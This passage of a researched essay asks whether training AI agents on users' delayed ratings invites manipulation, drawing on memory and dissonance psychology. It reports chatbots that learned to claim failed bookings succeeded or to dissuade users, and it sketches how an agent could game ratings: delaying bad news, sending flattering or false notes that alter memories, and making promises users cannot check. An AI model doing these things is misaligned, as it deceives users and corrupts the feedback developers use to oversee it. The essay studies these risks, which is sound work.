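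The attempted fixes did not work well. Mixing in standard safety data made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. It did improve the model's scores on tests for flattery and toxic language, which made the model look safer than it was. Even without the safety data, those tests missed most of the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original.

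Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but not reliably. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned instead to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

Users would eventually notice a missing ticket, but a user who decided not to go has nothing to discover. A delayed rating could therefore work much like this filter, removing only the influence that users find out about.

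Williams and colleagues acknowledge that real booking tools don't fail every time and that their simulated ratings don't represent users in general. They wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to measure how often it would, and their argument requires only that a small minority of real users give feedback like this. As evidence from people, they cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to convince evaluators of wrong answers.

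The main experiments used conversations of only one or two turns, which is the more serious gap in the evidence on delayed ratings. When the team tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the harm did not rise noticeably. The experiments are good evidence that training leads agents to influence users when doing so raises the reward, but they don't confirm the influence view's prediction that a longer horizon makes the harm worse.

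### Newer models and real people

Later training experiments have mostly found milder effects. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the choices of a simulated audience that compared sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Qwen's rate of disinformation in posts rose from 1.7% to between 4.0% and 4.8%, depending on the training method, and its rate of misrepresentation in sales pitches rose from 0.9% to at most 1.4%. Disinformation in Llama's posts fell from 7.8% to 6.6% or 5.5%, the only decline in ten comparisons across the two models and five kinds of harmful behaviour. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original's in 56% of 925 comparisons, so persuasion learned on simulated audiences can carry over to humans.

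Feedback from real users has produced similar but weaker pressures. When Han and colleagues trained a model on users' heart reactions, their predictor of those reactions sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores, and giving the reactions more weight in training lowered the model's helpfulness scores. The best counterevidence comes from the live test by Zhu and colleagues, in which signs of constructive engagement in users' conversations improved along with the return rate.

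But the training method seems to matter. The model in that live test had learned from a fixed set of its own better and worse replies. In simulation, Zhu and colleagues also trained a model that kept generating new replies and was optimised directly for the same blend of signals. Its replies grew from 116 words to 253 with little added content, users showed less insight, and more of them disengaged, although the blend was meant to reward insight and engagement.

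None of this training used the strongest current models. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), which tested frontier models without training them on ratings, found that the rate of manipulation varied widely with the scenario and the wording of the prompt. The highest rates occurred only when the instructions openly permitted manipulation, which instructions for deployed systems don't normally do. The models that manipulated most in one task did not reliably manipulate most in another, so a good result in a shopping test is weak evidence of how a model would behave over a month of giving health advice.

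An adviser can steer people without being marked down for it. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advised people while pursuing a hidden objective. The odds that people chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the adviser as helpful. Sabour and colleagues gave the model its objective, so the experiment shows how people react to steering but not whether training on ratings would produce it.

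There is also some evidence that contact with an AI changes the standards people use in later judgements. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that flattering AI has lasting effects on ordinary users, not only on the vulnerable people in news stories. The effects on each person were small. But if a user judges an assistant's advice partly by comparing it with talking to a friend, an assistant that makes talking to friends seem like hard work will get a better rating without having given better advice.

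## The case for counting experience as it happened

Even if the agent doesn't change a user's memory or standards, she still has to turn a month of Spanish lessons into one number on day 30. Psychologists have found that when people do this, they give a lot of weight to a few moments and very little to how long the experience lasted. An agent that controls the order and pacing of the lessons could therefore raise its rating without telling her anything false. On the third view, the developer would avoid this by adding up records made during the month.

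### Experienced and remembered utility

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman did much to develop this argument. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) separate two meanings of "utility". They use "experienced utility" for pleasure and pain, which is what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by the word, and "decision utility" for the weight an outcome carries in someone's choices, which is what economists now mean by it.

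Experienced utility can be measured during an episode or after it. Instant utility is how good or bad a moment feels, usually as the person reports it at the time. Remembered utility is the person's later judgment of the whole episode.

Their example is a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he has no preference between the toasters and keeps getting hurt. If the manufacturer surveyed him after a month, he would presumably rate both toasters the same.

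To judge an episode as a whole, *Back to Bentham?* proposes adding up instant utility over time:

$$U_{\text{total}}=\int_0^T u(t)\,dt$$

Here $u(t)$ is how the person feels at time $t$, with negative values for unpleasant moments, and $T$ is the length of the episode. No moment counts for more because it came first or last. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) argue for adding moments together using the example of a series of painful injections. If nine injections are worse than seven by the pain of two, then suffering adds up, so extra pain at the end can only make an episode worse. They call this principle temporal monotonicity.

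### The peak-end rule

Remembered utility doesn't follow the sum. According to the peak-end rule, it is close to the average of the most intense moment and the last one:

$$U_{\text{remembered}}\approx\frac{u_{\text{peak}}+u_{\text{end}}}{2}$$

This formula doesn't include length, and psychologists call people's tendency to ignore length when judging an experience duration neglect. Fredrickson and Kahneman showed people short films, some pleasant (a coral reef) and some unpleasant (an amputation), in versions of about 45 seconds and two minutes. Viewers used a sliding knob to report how they felt throughout, then judged each film as a whole. The peak-end average correlated at 0.77 with their overall judgments of the pleasant films and 0.69 with those of the unpleasant ones. With that average held constant, the length of the film made almost no difference to their judgments.

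The peak-end rule implies that adding discomfort to an experience can improve how it is remembered. In another early experiment, people read series of discomfort ratings, one for every five minutes of somebody else's unpleasant experience. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, even though it contains the same discomfort plus five more minutes at 4. Those extra minutes raise the total from 15 to 19, but they lower the peak-end average from 8 to (8 + 4)/2 = 6, because the last rating is now 4 instead of 8.

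In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) tested whether people would choose more pain. They asked 32 male students to hold one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, the students held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the water warmed by about one degree. The extra 30 seconds were still unpleasant, but less so for most of them. Half the students did the short trial first and half did the long one first. When told they would have to repeat one of the trials, 22 of the 32 chose the long one.

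The choices also varied as the rule predicts. Among the 21 students whose reported discomfort fell by at least two points (on a scale up to 14) during the extra half-minute, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other 11, who felt little or no relief, six chose the short trial and five chose the long one. Reporting discomfort throughout might have drawn the students' attention to the worst and last moments, so the team repeated the experiment without the live reports. In that version, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

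In the main experiment, 17 of the 32 students said correctly that the long trial had lasted longer, and the rest were wrong or noticed no difference. Kahneman and colleagues concluded that people often know how long an experience took but don't use that knowledge when they judge the experience.

*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports the best-known test outside the laboratory, a randomised trial with 682 colonoscopy patients. For about half the patients, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which was uncomfortable but hurt less than what came before. Patients reported their pain every minute and rated the whole procedure once the sedatives had worn off.

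| | Standard ending | Extended ending |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Remembered discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Length in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Average pain throughout (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The trial is good evidence that a gentler ending improves memory, but weaker evidence that patients who suffered more remembered less pain. Multiplying average pain by length gives roughly 99 for the standard procedure and 97 for the extended one, so the group with the better memories didn't have more pain in total. The extra minute can't have reduced anyone's total pain, but the extended group also happened to report slightly less pain in the earlier stages. The cold-water experiment is better evidence on this point because each student went through both versions.

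Chance could also explain the difference in return rates. It became statistically significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for patients' history, their reasons for the procedure and what the doctors found.

### How large the effect is

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and later evaluations, and an effect of duration close to zero. This strongly supports using the peak-end rule to predict evaluations, but the average of all the moments predicted them about as well. A month with a wonderful best day and a good last day is usually a good month, so a high correlation doesn't show that people ignore the other days. In the colonoscopy trial, remembered discomfort correlated more strongly with average pain (0.56) than with the worst pain (0.44) or the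 final pain (0.33).

Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, separated these influences in daily life. For four weeks, close to the 30 days of the language course, they asked 1,889 people four or five times a day how happy they felt. Afterwards they asked for a summary, with wording that varied from person to person. The table shows how much of the variation in the summaries the average of the momentary reports explained, and how much more the best and last moments or weeks explained.

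| What people judged | Average alone | Plus best and last moments | Plus best and last weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| How happy they are in general | 45.7% | 48.1% | 46.9% |
| How happy they felt over the past four weeks | 34.2% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| What their average answer had been | 54.9% | 55.1% | 56.3% |

The additions are small, and only 10 of the 18 separate peak and end effects were statistically significant. For the question about the past four weeks, the best moment had no detectable influence. The last week had an influence beyond its share in the four-week average, with an extra weight about half that of the average itself, although this estimate is imprecise. So a well-designed ending seems much less able to change how people remember a real month than how they remember a minute in cold water.

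Some experiments have found no peak-end effect. An earlier study reported that people are less satisfied with a good present followed by a lesser one than with the good present alone. *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (2019) describes three attempts to reproduce this result with 988 people aged 2 to 97, none of which succeeded in any age group.

The main uncertainty for a delayed rating is whether the peak-end rule still holds by the time people give it. In *Temporal Sequence Effects*, Montgomery and Unnava (2009) found that a delay before the evaluation can reverse people's preferences between sequences of events, because the final moments become harder to recall. *Hedonic Evaluation over Short and Long Retention Intervals* (2012) reports two experiments in which the peak and the end shaped evaluations after a short interval but not after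 a long one, and places the change somewhere between three and seven weeks. A survey on day 30 falls inside that range. However, an early study of colonoscopy patients found that their worst and final pain still predicted their evaluations a month later.

Beginnings can matter more than endings, too. *First impressions or good endings?* (Sinclair, Wang and Adcock, 2024) reports nine studies in which 569 people opened boxes of objects that varied in value, though every box had the same total value. Asked soon afterwards, people preferred the boxes with the valuable objects at the start. After a night's delay, they liked a cluster of valuable objects equally well wherever it came, except that people who had given an early evaluation still preferred early rewards. Collecting an immediate rating might therefore affect the delayed one.

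All this makes it hard for a person to design a month that would earn the best rating. It hinders training less, because training doesn't require a theory of how memory works.

### What an agent could do with it

Suppose a learner's frustration in the three parts of a lesson is 2, 5 and 8, and the agent reorders the same exercises so that it becomes 5, 8 and 2. The total is still 15, but the peak-end average drops from 8 to 5. She does the same work but remembers it as less frustrating. Nobody should mind this, and it may make her more willing to open the app the next day.

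Ending each session on a success can also leave the learner worse off, though. If the agent replaces a hard exercise that she needed with an easy one, she learns less. If it adds the easy exercise and keeps everything else, the session takes more of her time, and duration neglect suggests that she will hardly lower her rating for that. An agent that spreads twenty hours of useful teaching over forty could get much the same rating. This effect has limits, since Kahneman and colleagues expect people to notice when something takes much longer than they thought it would.

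Giving a user bad news in the middle of the month can be better for her than giving it at the end. If she is falling behind, hearing it on day 12 gives her time to switch courses. But if the agent discovers the problem on day 29, telling her at once would spoil the end of the month just before the survey. An agent trained on the day-30 rating would therefore gain by waiting until day 31.

A pleasant last contact, such as a warm message on the evening before the survey, adds a minute or two of pleasure to her month. Under the peak-end rule, it could count for as much as her best lesson if she treats it as the end of the course. That is a guess, because the experiments varied how an experience ended and didn't add a friendly message days later.

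Asking someone else to judge the month wouldn't necessarily help. In the early colonoscopy study, physicians also rated each patient's overall discomfort, and *Back to Bentham?* reports that the physicians apparently followed the same rule. Their views on whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic were almost unrelated to how long the procedure took.

### Whose verdict should count

Psychologists sometimes describe the conflict as one between an experiencing self and a remembering self. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asks what a doctor should do when prolonging a patient's pain would make the patient judge the whole episode less bad. Asking the patient doesn't settle the question, because the answer can depend on when the doctor asks. Kahneman and colleagues point out that few people would agree in advance to extra pain for a better memory, but people who had been through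 both versions would generally choose the longer one again.

Kahneman and colleagues think the students in the cold-water experiment made a mistake, rather than deciding that a better memory was worth another 30 seconds of discomfort. On average, the students rated the long trial as less uncomfortable overall, but it included all the pain of the short trial and more. The researchers also doubt that any student offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have preferred to keep a hand in the water.

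This is convincing for cold water, where hardly anything matters except how it feels. But someone taking a language course may feel bored and embarrassed on most days and still be right to think the month well spent, because she can now hold a conversation. Adding up her daily feelings could favour the easier course with the cheerful notes, even though it taught her less. *Back to Bentham?* doesn't claim that pleasure is all that matters, and it applies its account only where a separate value judgment has made experience a relevant criterion.

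A defender of the third view can reply that achievement should be recorded separately, for example with the two language tests. That seems right, but it leaves two totals, and someone has to decide how much Spanish is worth an hour of boredom. The learner is the obvious person to ask, but she can't answer sensibly until she has sat through the boredom and learned the Spanish.

The user's later verdict may also rest on facts she didn't know at the time. The customer who bought the wrong television was happy with it until she learned its resolution, so a record of her feelings before then would show a successful purchase. The reply is that learning a new fact is different from misremembering an old feeling. The students in the cold-water experiment had learned nothing that could justify their verdict. When a user does learn new facts, she can revise her judgement with her earlier reports in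 front of her. But later judgement then has a role again, which the simplest version of the third view was meant to avoid.

Memories also have effects. Among the colonoscopy patients, 45% of those who ranked the procedure as the worst of eight unpleasant experiences came back for another, compared with 64% of those who ranked it as the least bad. If a less unpleasant memory brings someone back for a screening that catches a cancer, the extra minute was well worth it. Remembering can also be a pleasure, and *Back to Bentham?* allows a single outcome to include both a safari and the later evenings of slides and stories.

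We can count the cancer screening and the evenings of slides in the total as further outcomes without treating the remembered score as the benefit. A rosy memory is then good or bad depending on what it leads to. If it leads the learner to buy another course that teaches her little, the memory has harmed her.

Training an agent on the sum of a user's momentary feelings would go further. That sum is a version of the real-time objective, under which turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist became worthwhile by the third step. Experience sampling would make the agent's score depend less on what the user remembers, but the agent could still influence how she feels when the prompt arrives. For example, an agent scored on her mood each morning would have a reason to send her a compliment just before she reports it.

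## How people revise their own view of past choices

A learner can misremember how her month went even if her agent said nothing to her during it. People tend to remember an option they chose as better than it was, and after a course they may remember their earlier skills as worse than they were. These errors support the influence view only if their size depends on something the agent does, such as how it describes a choice or what it promises in advance.

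### Memory for the chosen option

Mather, Shafir and Johnson (2000), in *Misremembrance of Options Past*, asked students to choose between two imaginary job candidates, blind dates or roommates. Each option had a list of good features ("good at resolving conflicts") and bad ones ("easily annoyed"). Five to 45 minutes later, the students saw the features again, mixed with some new ones, and had to say which option each feature belonged to or that it was new.

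To measure which option a student's memory favoured, the researchers calculated

$$(P_A+N_B)-(N_A+P_B),$$

where $P_A$ and $N_A$ are the shares of the positive and negative features that she assigned to option A, and $P_B$ and $N_B$ are the same for option B. They rescaled the results so that the average student scored zero, and reversed the sign for students who had chosen B. A positive score then means that a student's memory favoured the option she had chosen. The group averages ran from 0.22 standard deviations for job candidates and dates to 0.44 in one of the roommate groups. Students who had to cross out the roommate they didn't want, instead of circling the one they did, showed the same pattern.

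Psychologists call this choice-supportive memory. Paying more attention to the preferred option can't explain all of it, because students in the larger roommate groups also credited their choice with good features that appeared in neither description. The bias applied mainly to good features; students remembered bad ones more accurately, with little or no bias toward the chosen option. So a learner might credit her Spanish course with strengths it lacked, but she will probably remember that half the recordings were inaudible.

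It is also possible that choosing has no effect on memory. A student who happened to notice option A's good points would be more likely both to choose A and to remember it fondly. Henkel and Mather (2007), in *Memory attributions for choices*, tested this by giving people false beliefs about what they had chosen. Sixty-one students chose between pairs of roommates, internships, apartments, cars and dates. A week later, the researchers reminded them of their choices, but two of the reminders were false.

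Only four students said they thought they had chosen differently. Nine more left the question about their reasons blank for at least one false choice, and the researchers excluded all thirteen to be safe. Among the other 48, the average score in favour of the supposed choice was 0.50 after false reminders and 0.47 after true ones. When told they had picked an option they had actually turned down, students remembered it about as favourably as one they had picked. They also rated memories that favoured the supposed choice as more vivid than those that didn't. They still recognised about 80% of the features, so forgetting the lists doesn't explain the results.

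The bias in favor of a chosen option depends on what people believe about the choice when they try to remember it. In earlier experiments that Henkel and Mather review, it also appeared when somebody else chose for a person who thought the choice was made in her interest, but it disappeared when she knew the choice was random. So an assistant that picks a course for a user would get much the same benefit as one that lets her pick, provided she trusts its reasons. Since most people who take an agent's advice think there was a good reason for it, this bias should make good and bad advice seem better by about the same amount. An agent might gain a little by always giving a reason for its pick, even a weak one.

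The choices in these experiments were hypothetical. Mather and colleagues suggest that emotional investment could strengthen the bias in real life, while richer memories of important decisions could counteract it. After a month of lessons, a learner has many memories of the course she took but knows the course she rejected only from a description, so her memory of the rejected course is probably easier to distort. That memory matters because the benefit of the advice depends on what she would have done without it.

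### Choice blindness in AI feedback

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried a similar deception on people doing the kind of rating work that developers use to train chatbots. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and chose the better one in each. They then had to justify some of their choices on a page that showed only the chosen response. On four of the 20 trials, the page instead showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that said they had chosen it.

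Participants pointed out the swap in 18 of the 200 swapped trials, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of their swaps. Psychologists call this failure "choice blindness". In the original experiments, people chose the more attractive of two faces, were then shown the face they had rejected, and often defended it as their choice. They missed 87% of those swaps.

The 91% overstates how many people took on a new preference, though. Wu had language models sort the written justifications by which response they described, and checked the results:

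| What the justification described | Share of swapped trials |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9.0% |
| The response the person had originally selected | 34.5% |
| The substituted response | 21.0% |
| Neither in particular ("Good response. I like it") | 35.5% |

In a third of the trials, people looking at the substituted text gave reasons that fitted their real choice. Only a fifth of the justifications clearly drew on the substitute. Some of the others may have come from people who noticed something odd but didn't bother to object, which a developer who collects only the label couldn't detect.

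The task also made swaps easy to miss. Participants had no history with the text and no stake in it, and they couldn't see the two responses side by side when they wrote their reasons. Many of their preferences must have been weak, because they agreed with the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In studies of moral opinions, which people already hold before the experiment, participants immediately noticed between a third and a half of the swaps. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often construct a judgement on the spot when the material is unfamiliar or involves values, but that judgements of clear differences in quality are probably more stable.

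Choice blindness is better evidence about users' memory of what an agent told them than about their memory of how things turned out. A user who has lived with an outcome for a month knows it better than someone knows two paragraphs they have just read. If the developer's survey told the Spanish learner that she had spent the month on a German course, she would notice. But she might well not notice a wrong summary of the agent's advice, which she read once, on day 1, and has had no reason to reread.

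Wu also tested how mistaken labels affect a model trained to predict people's preferences. Flipping 10% of the labels at random lowered a small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and flipping 30% lowered it by 4.5. But the average gap between its scores for better and worse responses halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, or about 33% in a larger model. Flipping the same number of labels did far more damage when the choice was close, which is also when people are most likely to be unsure what they preferred. A developer who tracked only accuracy could miss much of this. However, random flips mostly weaken the reward, while a distortion that an agent could cause would push it in a particular direction.

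### Free choice and its statistical flaw

A learner who picked her own course, paid $400 for it and got up at six every morning to take it has a motive to conclude that it was worth it. According to the psychologist Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel discomfort when their beliefs and actions conflict, and they often relieve it by changing the belief. If the effect is strong, an agent could raise its ratings by getting users to commit to a choice, whether or not the choice helped them.

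For over fifty years, psychologists tested part of this theory with the free-choice method. People rank items such as art prints, choose between two that they ranked close together, and then rank them all again. The chosen item usually rises and the rejected one falls, and researchers took this as proof that choosing changes preferences. Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that the same shift in rankings can happen when nobody's preferences change.

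Suppose a hundred people all rank print A seventh and print B ninth. For 75 of them that is accurate, but the other 25 ranked the prints in a hurry and really have the two the other way round. Everyone then chooses the print they truly prefer, and everyone ranks accurately the second time. The 75 choose A and change nothing. Each of the 25 chooses B, which rises two places while A falls two, for a total shift of four places in favour of the chosen print. Averaged over everyone, the shift is

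$$\frac{75\times 0+25\times 4}{100}=1.$$

In the experiment, the rankings shift one place towards the chosen print, although no one has changed their mind. The choice revealed which of the first rankings were mistaken.

Researchers often dropped people like the 25, whose choice contradicted their ranking, and compared the rest with a control group that ranked twice without choosing. This doesn't solve the problem, because the control group still includes its own hasty rankers. Their corrections move A and B four places in the other direction, so the control group averages −1. The 75 who remain in the choice group average 0, so the difference is again one place.

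Chen and Risen confirmed the problem by having people do both rankings before they chose. The rankings still shifted towards the item that people went on to choose, even though the choice couldn't have affected them. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later found that Chen and Risen's general theorem is wrong as stated, though it holds in a special case. The old experiments are still inconclusive, because a single case like the art prints is enough to show that a shift in rankings doesn't prove a change in preferences.

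Since then, researchers have designed experiments that avoid the flaw. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman's meta-analysis of these experiments, *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, concluded that choosing does change preferences. But a large preregistered online experiment, reported in *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021), found no effect of merely choosing, at least for decisions involving risk. The effect probably exists, but a developer couldn't assume that it applies to every kind of advice.

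### Stressing that the choice is free

In the other main test of dissonance, people argue against their own views. For example, students who oppose higher tuition fees write an essay in favour of them. The researchers tell some students to write it and remind the others that they are free to refuse. In theory, the students who felt free can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so they should change their attitudes more.

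Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues ran this experiment in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants (*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 2024). A third group, also free to refuse, wrote about other university policies. Everyone then rated the unpopular policy from 1 to 9.

| Essay | Felt freedom to refuse (1–9) | Support for the policy (1–9) |
|---|---|---|
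| For the policy, reminded of free choice | 6.50 | 2.60 |
| For the policy, told to write | 4.44 | 2.66 |
| About other policies, reminded of free choice | 6.91 | 2.14 |

The reminder made students feel freer but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. Writing the essay shifted their attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Students reported more discomfort and conflict when they argued against their own view, which suggests that dissonance might explain the shift. But those who felt the most discomfort ended up supporting the policy less. Vaidis and colleagues say students may simply have persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments.

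Critics of the replication argued that even the students who were told to write felt moderately free, so they may have felt dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answered that in nine earlier studies the corresponding group had felt even freer, and that researchers had still read the results as support for the theory. Most of the earlier experiments had fewer than 30 people in each condition, and the one that the 39 laboratories modeled theirs on had ten. Sleegers and colleagues claim to have cast serious doubt on this way of testing dissonance theory, but not to have refuted the theory itself.

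This suggests that an agent would do little for its rating by adding "but it's entirely your decision" to a recommendation. It would do better by asking the learner every Friday for three ways her lessons are helping, because she would then be writing the argument for the course herself. It is unclear how long the effect would last, because the students gave their opinions right after writing the essay.

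The replication didn't vary what people paid or how hard they worked, so it doesn't show whether an expensive or exhausting course earns a better rating than a cheaper or easier one that teaches the same amount.

### Remembering a worse starting point

People can also overrate a course by misremembering what they were like before it. In 1984 the psychologists Michael Conway and Michael Ross published an experiment with students who wanted to study better. The students rated their study skills, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to a study-skills course or a waiting list. The course did not improve their grades. When it ended, everyone tried to recall their original ratings. Students who had taken the course recalled lower ratings than they had given, while those on the waiting list made no consistent error. Those who took the course also reported more improvement, and later remembered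 their grades for that term as better than they were.

Students on the waiting list didn't make this error, so the passing of time wasn't enough to cause it. Students who took the course expected it to improve their skills. Their skills seemed much the same afterward, so they could only find an improvement by lowering their estimate of their earlier skills. The Spanish learner might do the same on day 30 if she can still barely order a coffee.

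Even without a course, people often look down on their earlier selves. *From chump to champ* (2001) describes six studies in which people criticised their distant past selves more than their present ones. In one study, they did this even though ratings from the time showed no improvement. They also saw more improvement in themselves than in siblings or acquaintances over the same period. The theory is that people criticise their distant selves but speak well of recent ones, because the recent ones still reflect on them. If so, a survey after a year would contain more of this error than a survey after 30 days.

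The direction of the error depends on what people are judging. Green, Moloney and colleagues followed one class of students through four years of college. Just before graduation, the students remembered having had less self-esteem, personal growth and purpose in life than they had reported earlier, but more satisfaction with their lives. An agent that helps with self-confidence might therefore get undeserved credit from users who remember being less confident than they were, while one that tries to make users happier might get too little credit from users who overestimate how happy they used to be.

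### What the label promises

*Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes* (Greenwald et al., 1991) reports the most useful experiment for judging what an agent could do with these errors. The experiment tested commercial cassette tapes whose makers claimed that inaudible messages would improve listeners' memory or raise their self-esteem. The 237 participants all wanted one of these effects, and used the tapes for about a month as the manufacturers recommended. The researchers varied the labels and the contents independently, so some people who thought they had memory tapes were listening to self-esteem tapes, and the reverse.

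Neither kind of tape did what its maker claimed. Everyone's scores for both memory and self-esteem rose somewhat, which the researchers attributed to a general placebo effect. Yet more than a third of the participants had the illusion of improving in the area named on their tape's label.

*Inaudible subliminal tapes bring intangible results, study says*, a 1990 Deseret News article, describes a similar result from research by Anthony Pratkanis, one of Greenwald's co-authors. The tapes made no difference on any of 14 tests, but volunteers who got "self-esteem" tapes were almost three times as likely to say their self-esteem had improved as those who got "memory" tapes.

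An agent chooses how to label its own advice. It can present the same 30-day course as a way to learn grammar, feel at ease with strangers or keep the brain young, and the tape experiment suggests that many users would then perceive whichever improvement it named, even if nobody contacted them during the month. In the experiment, about a month of experience didn't correct this effect, and a rating on day 30 would come after a similar period.

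The tapes could easily create illusions, though, because people have no simple way to tell whether their memory has improved a little. A Spanish learner who expected to be fluent, by contrast, finds out that she isn't when she can't follow a waiter's reply. Training an agent on delayed ratings would therefore create an incentive for it to promise things that users can't easily check, such as more confidence or a sharper mind.

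### Which errors an agent can steer

Choice-supportive memory and the habit of looking down on one's past self affect nearly everyone who follows an agent's advice. When an agent is choosing which of two Spanish courses to recommend, these biases raise the user's later rating by about the same amount for either course.

That changes when the best advice is to do nothing. Suppose the learner's Spanish is already good enough for her trip. If the agent tells her so, she is like a student on the waiting list, with no course to justify and so no reason to misremember how good her Spanish was. If it sells her a useless course, she may remember her Spanish as worse than it was and report that the agent helped her. Training on these ratings would favour selling the course, even if the agent said nothing more to her after she bought it. A language test on day 1 would catch this error.

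The size of the error also depends on what the agent promises. The evidence for this is good because the researchers assigned the labels at random. There is also some evidence that having users write down the merits of what they chose has an effect, but that evidence covers only opinions given minutes later.

The evidence on commitment is weaker. Stressing that users are free to choose made no difference in the largest test, and letting them choose may raise their opinion of the choice only in some settings. An agent might get a higher rating for a course that took a lot of the learner's money and sleep, but she might just as easily rate the agent lower for that reason.

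## Whether an agent can change what users remember happening

On day 20, the assistant sends the Spanish learner a note congratulating her on getting through last week's restaurant dialogue without a hint, when she actually needed three. She may spot the mistake, or she may feel pleased and, on day 30, remember a dialogue that went well. A label or a promise affects what she expects before the course begins, but this note would change her memory of a lesson she has already had.

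Misleading information that people receive after an event can alter their memory of it, which psychologists call the misinformation effect. In 1974, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going. People gave higher speeds when asked about cars that "smashed into" each other than about cars that "hit" each other. A week later, those who had heard "smashed" were also more likely to remember broken glass, although there wasn't any.

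### Why delay helps a false detail

*The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) reviews the hundreds of experiments that followed. In most of them, researchers show people an event, slip in a false detail and then test their memory of the original. The usual explanation is that people remember the false detail but forget where they got it, so they mistake something they heard later for something they saw.

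People accept false details more easily when they encounter them long after the event, perhaps because the original memory has faded and they no longer notice the mismatch. Repetition also makes people more likely to accept them. In one experiment, people who encountered a false detail three times while answering questions about a burglary film accepted it more often than people who encountered it once. So a user should be more likely to accept a false detail about a day 3 lesson if the agent mentions it on day 28 rather than day 4, and an agent that writes every week can repeat it. This is some of the better evidence for the influence view, because the delay itself makes the user easier to mislead.

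A meta-analysis that Loftus and colleagues cite found that warning people after they had encountered misinformation cut its effect by nearly half on average, though the warning did nothing in some studies and removed the effect completely in others. Warnings about a specific detail work much better than general ones. A developer could easily put a general warning in the day-30 survey, but to give a specific one, it would need to know which of the agent's statements were false.

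Some people in these experiments may only be reporting what they think is the right answer. Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), in *The misinformation effect*, tested this with a car accident filmed in the video game Grand Theft Auto. Participants later read statements from supposed witnesses, some of whom named the wrong traffic sign, and those who read about the wrong sign reported the correct one less often. In a second experiment, participants bet points on their answers, which makes it costly to repeat a witness's claim without believing it. The effect shrank but didn't disappear. (The second memory test also offered four answers instead of two, so the betting may not explain the whole drop.)

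Whether the agent changed what a user remembers or only what she reports hardly matters for training. If the learner gives five stars because the assistant told her the month went well, the rating rises whether or not she remembers it that way. But the two problems need different remedies, because asking people to be careful, or paying them for accuracy, can only help with answers they don't really believe.

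In a third experiment, Wiechert and colleagues presented the misleading information before the accident and found no misinformation effect. They caution that the reversed order may itself have affected the result. Still, the finding suggests that the self-help tapes, whose labels people read in advance, created their illusions through something other than the misinformation effect.

### Advertising after the purchase

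The closest older parallel to an agent that improves its own ratings comes from marketing. In Braun's (1999) *Postexperience Advertising Effects on Consumer Memory*, people tasted a juice and then saw advertising for it, which changed how they remembered the taste. Braun explains this as another case of people losing track of the source, in which they mix up the advertisement's words and pictures with their memory of drinking the juice.

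Remembering how a juice tasted is closer to rating a product than remembering broken glass is, because people would rate a juice mostly on its taste. But taste is also about the easiest kind of memory to change, since it lasts a few seconds, people have few words for it, and nothing remains afterwards to compare the memory with. A month of lessons leaves far more to check a memory against. On the other hand, an agent can write about what a particular learner did last Tuesday, while an advertisement has to suit everyone who buys the juice.

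Advertising can even lead some people to remember an event that cannot have happened. Loftus and colleagues describe an experiment with a doctored Disney flyer that showed Bugs Bunny at Disneyland. Afterwards, 16% of participants remembered shaking his hand there, although he is a Warner Bros. character. Most participants did not, so a flattering note from an agent might also leave most users' memories unchanged.

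### A chatbot that praised wrong answers

The robbery-video experiment by Chan and colleagues had four groups. One group answered 25 yes-or-no questions from a generative chatbot that praised wrong answers. A second answered the same questions in a written survey, a third answered them for a scripted chatbot that gave no feedback, and a fourth went straight to the memory test. Five of the questions were misleading. For example, one asked about a security camera at the spot "where the robbers dropped off the car", but the robbers had arrived on foot.

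The table shows what share of the five false details people in each group reported as true, right away and a week later.

| Group | Right away | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
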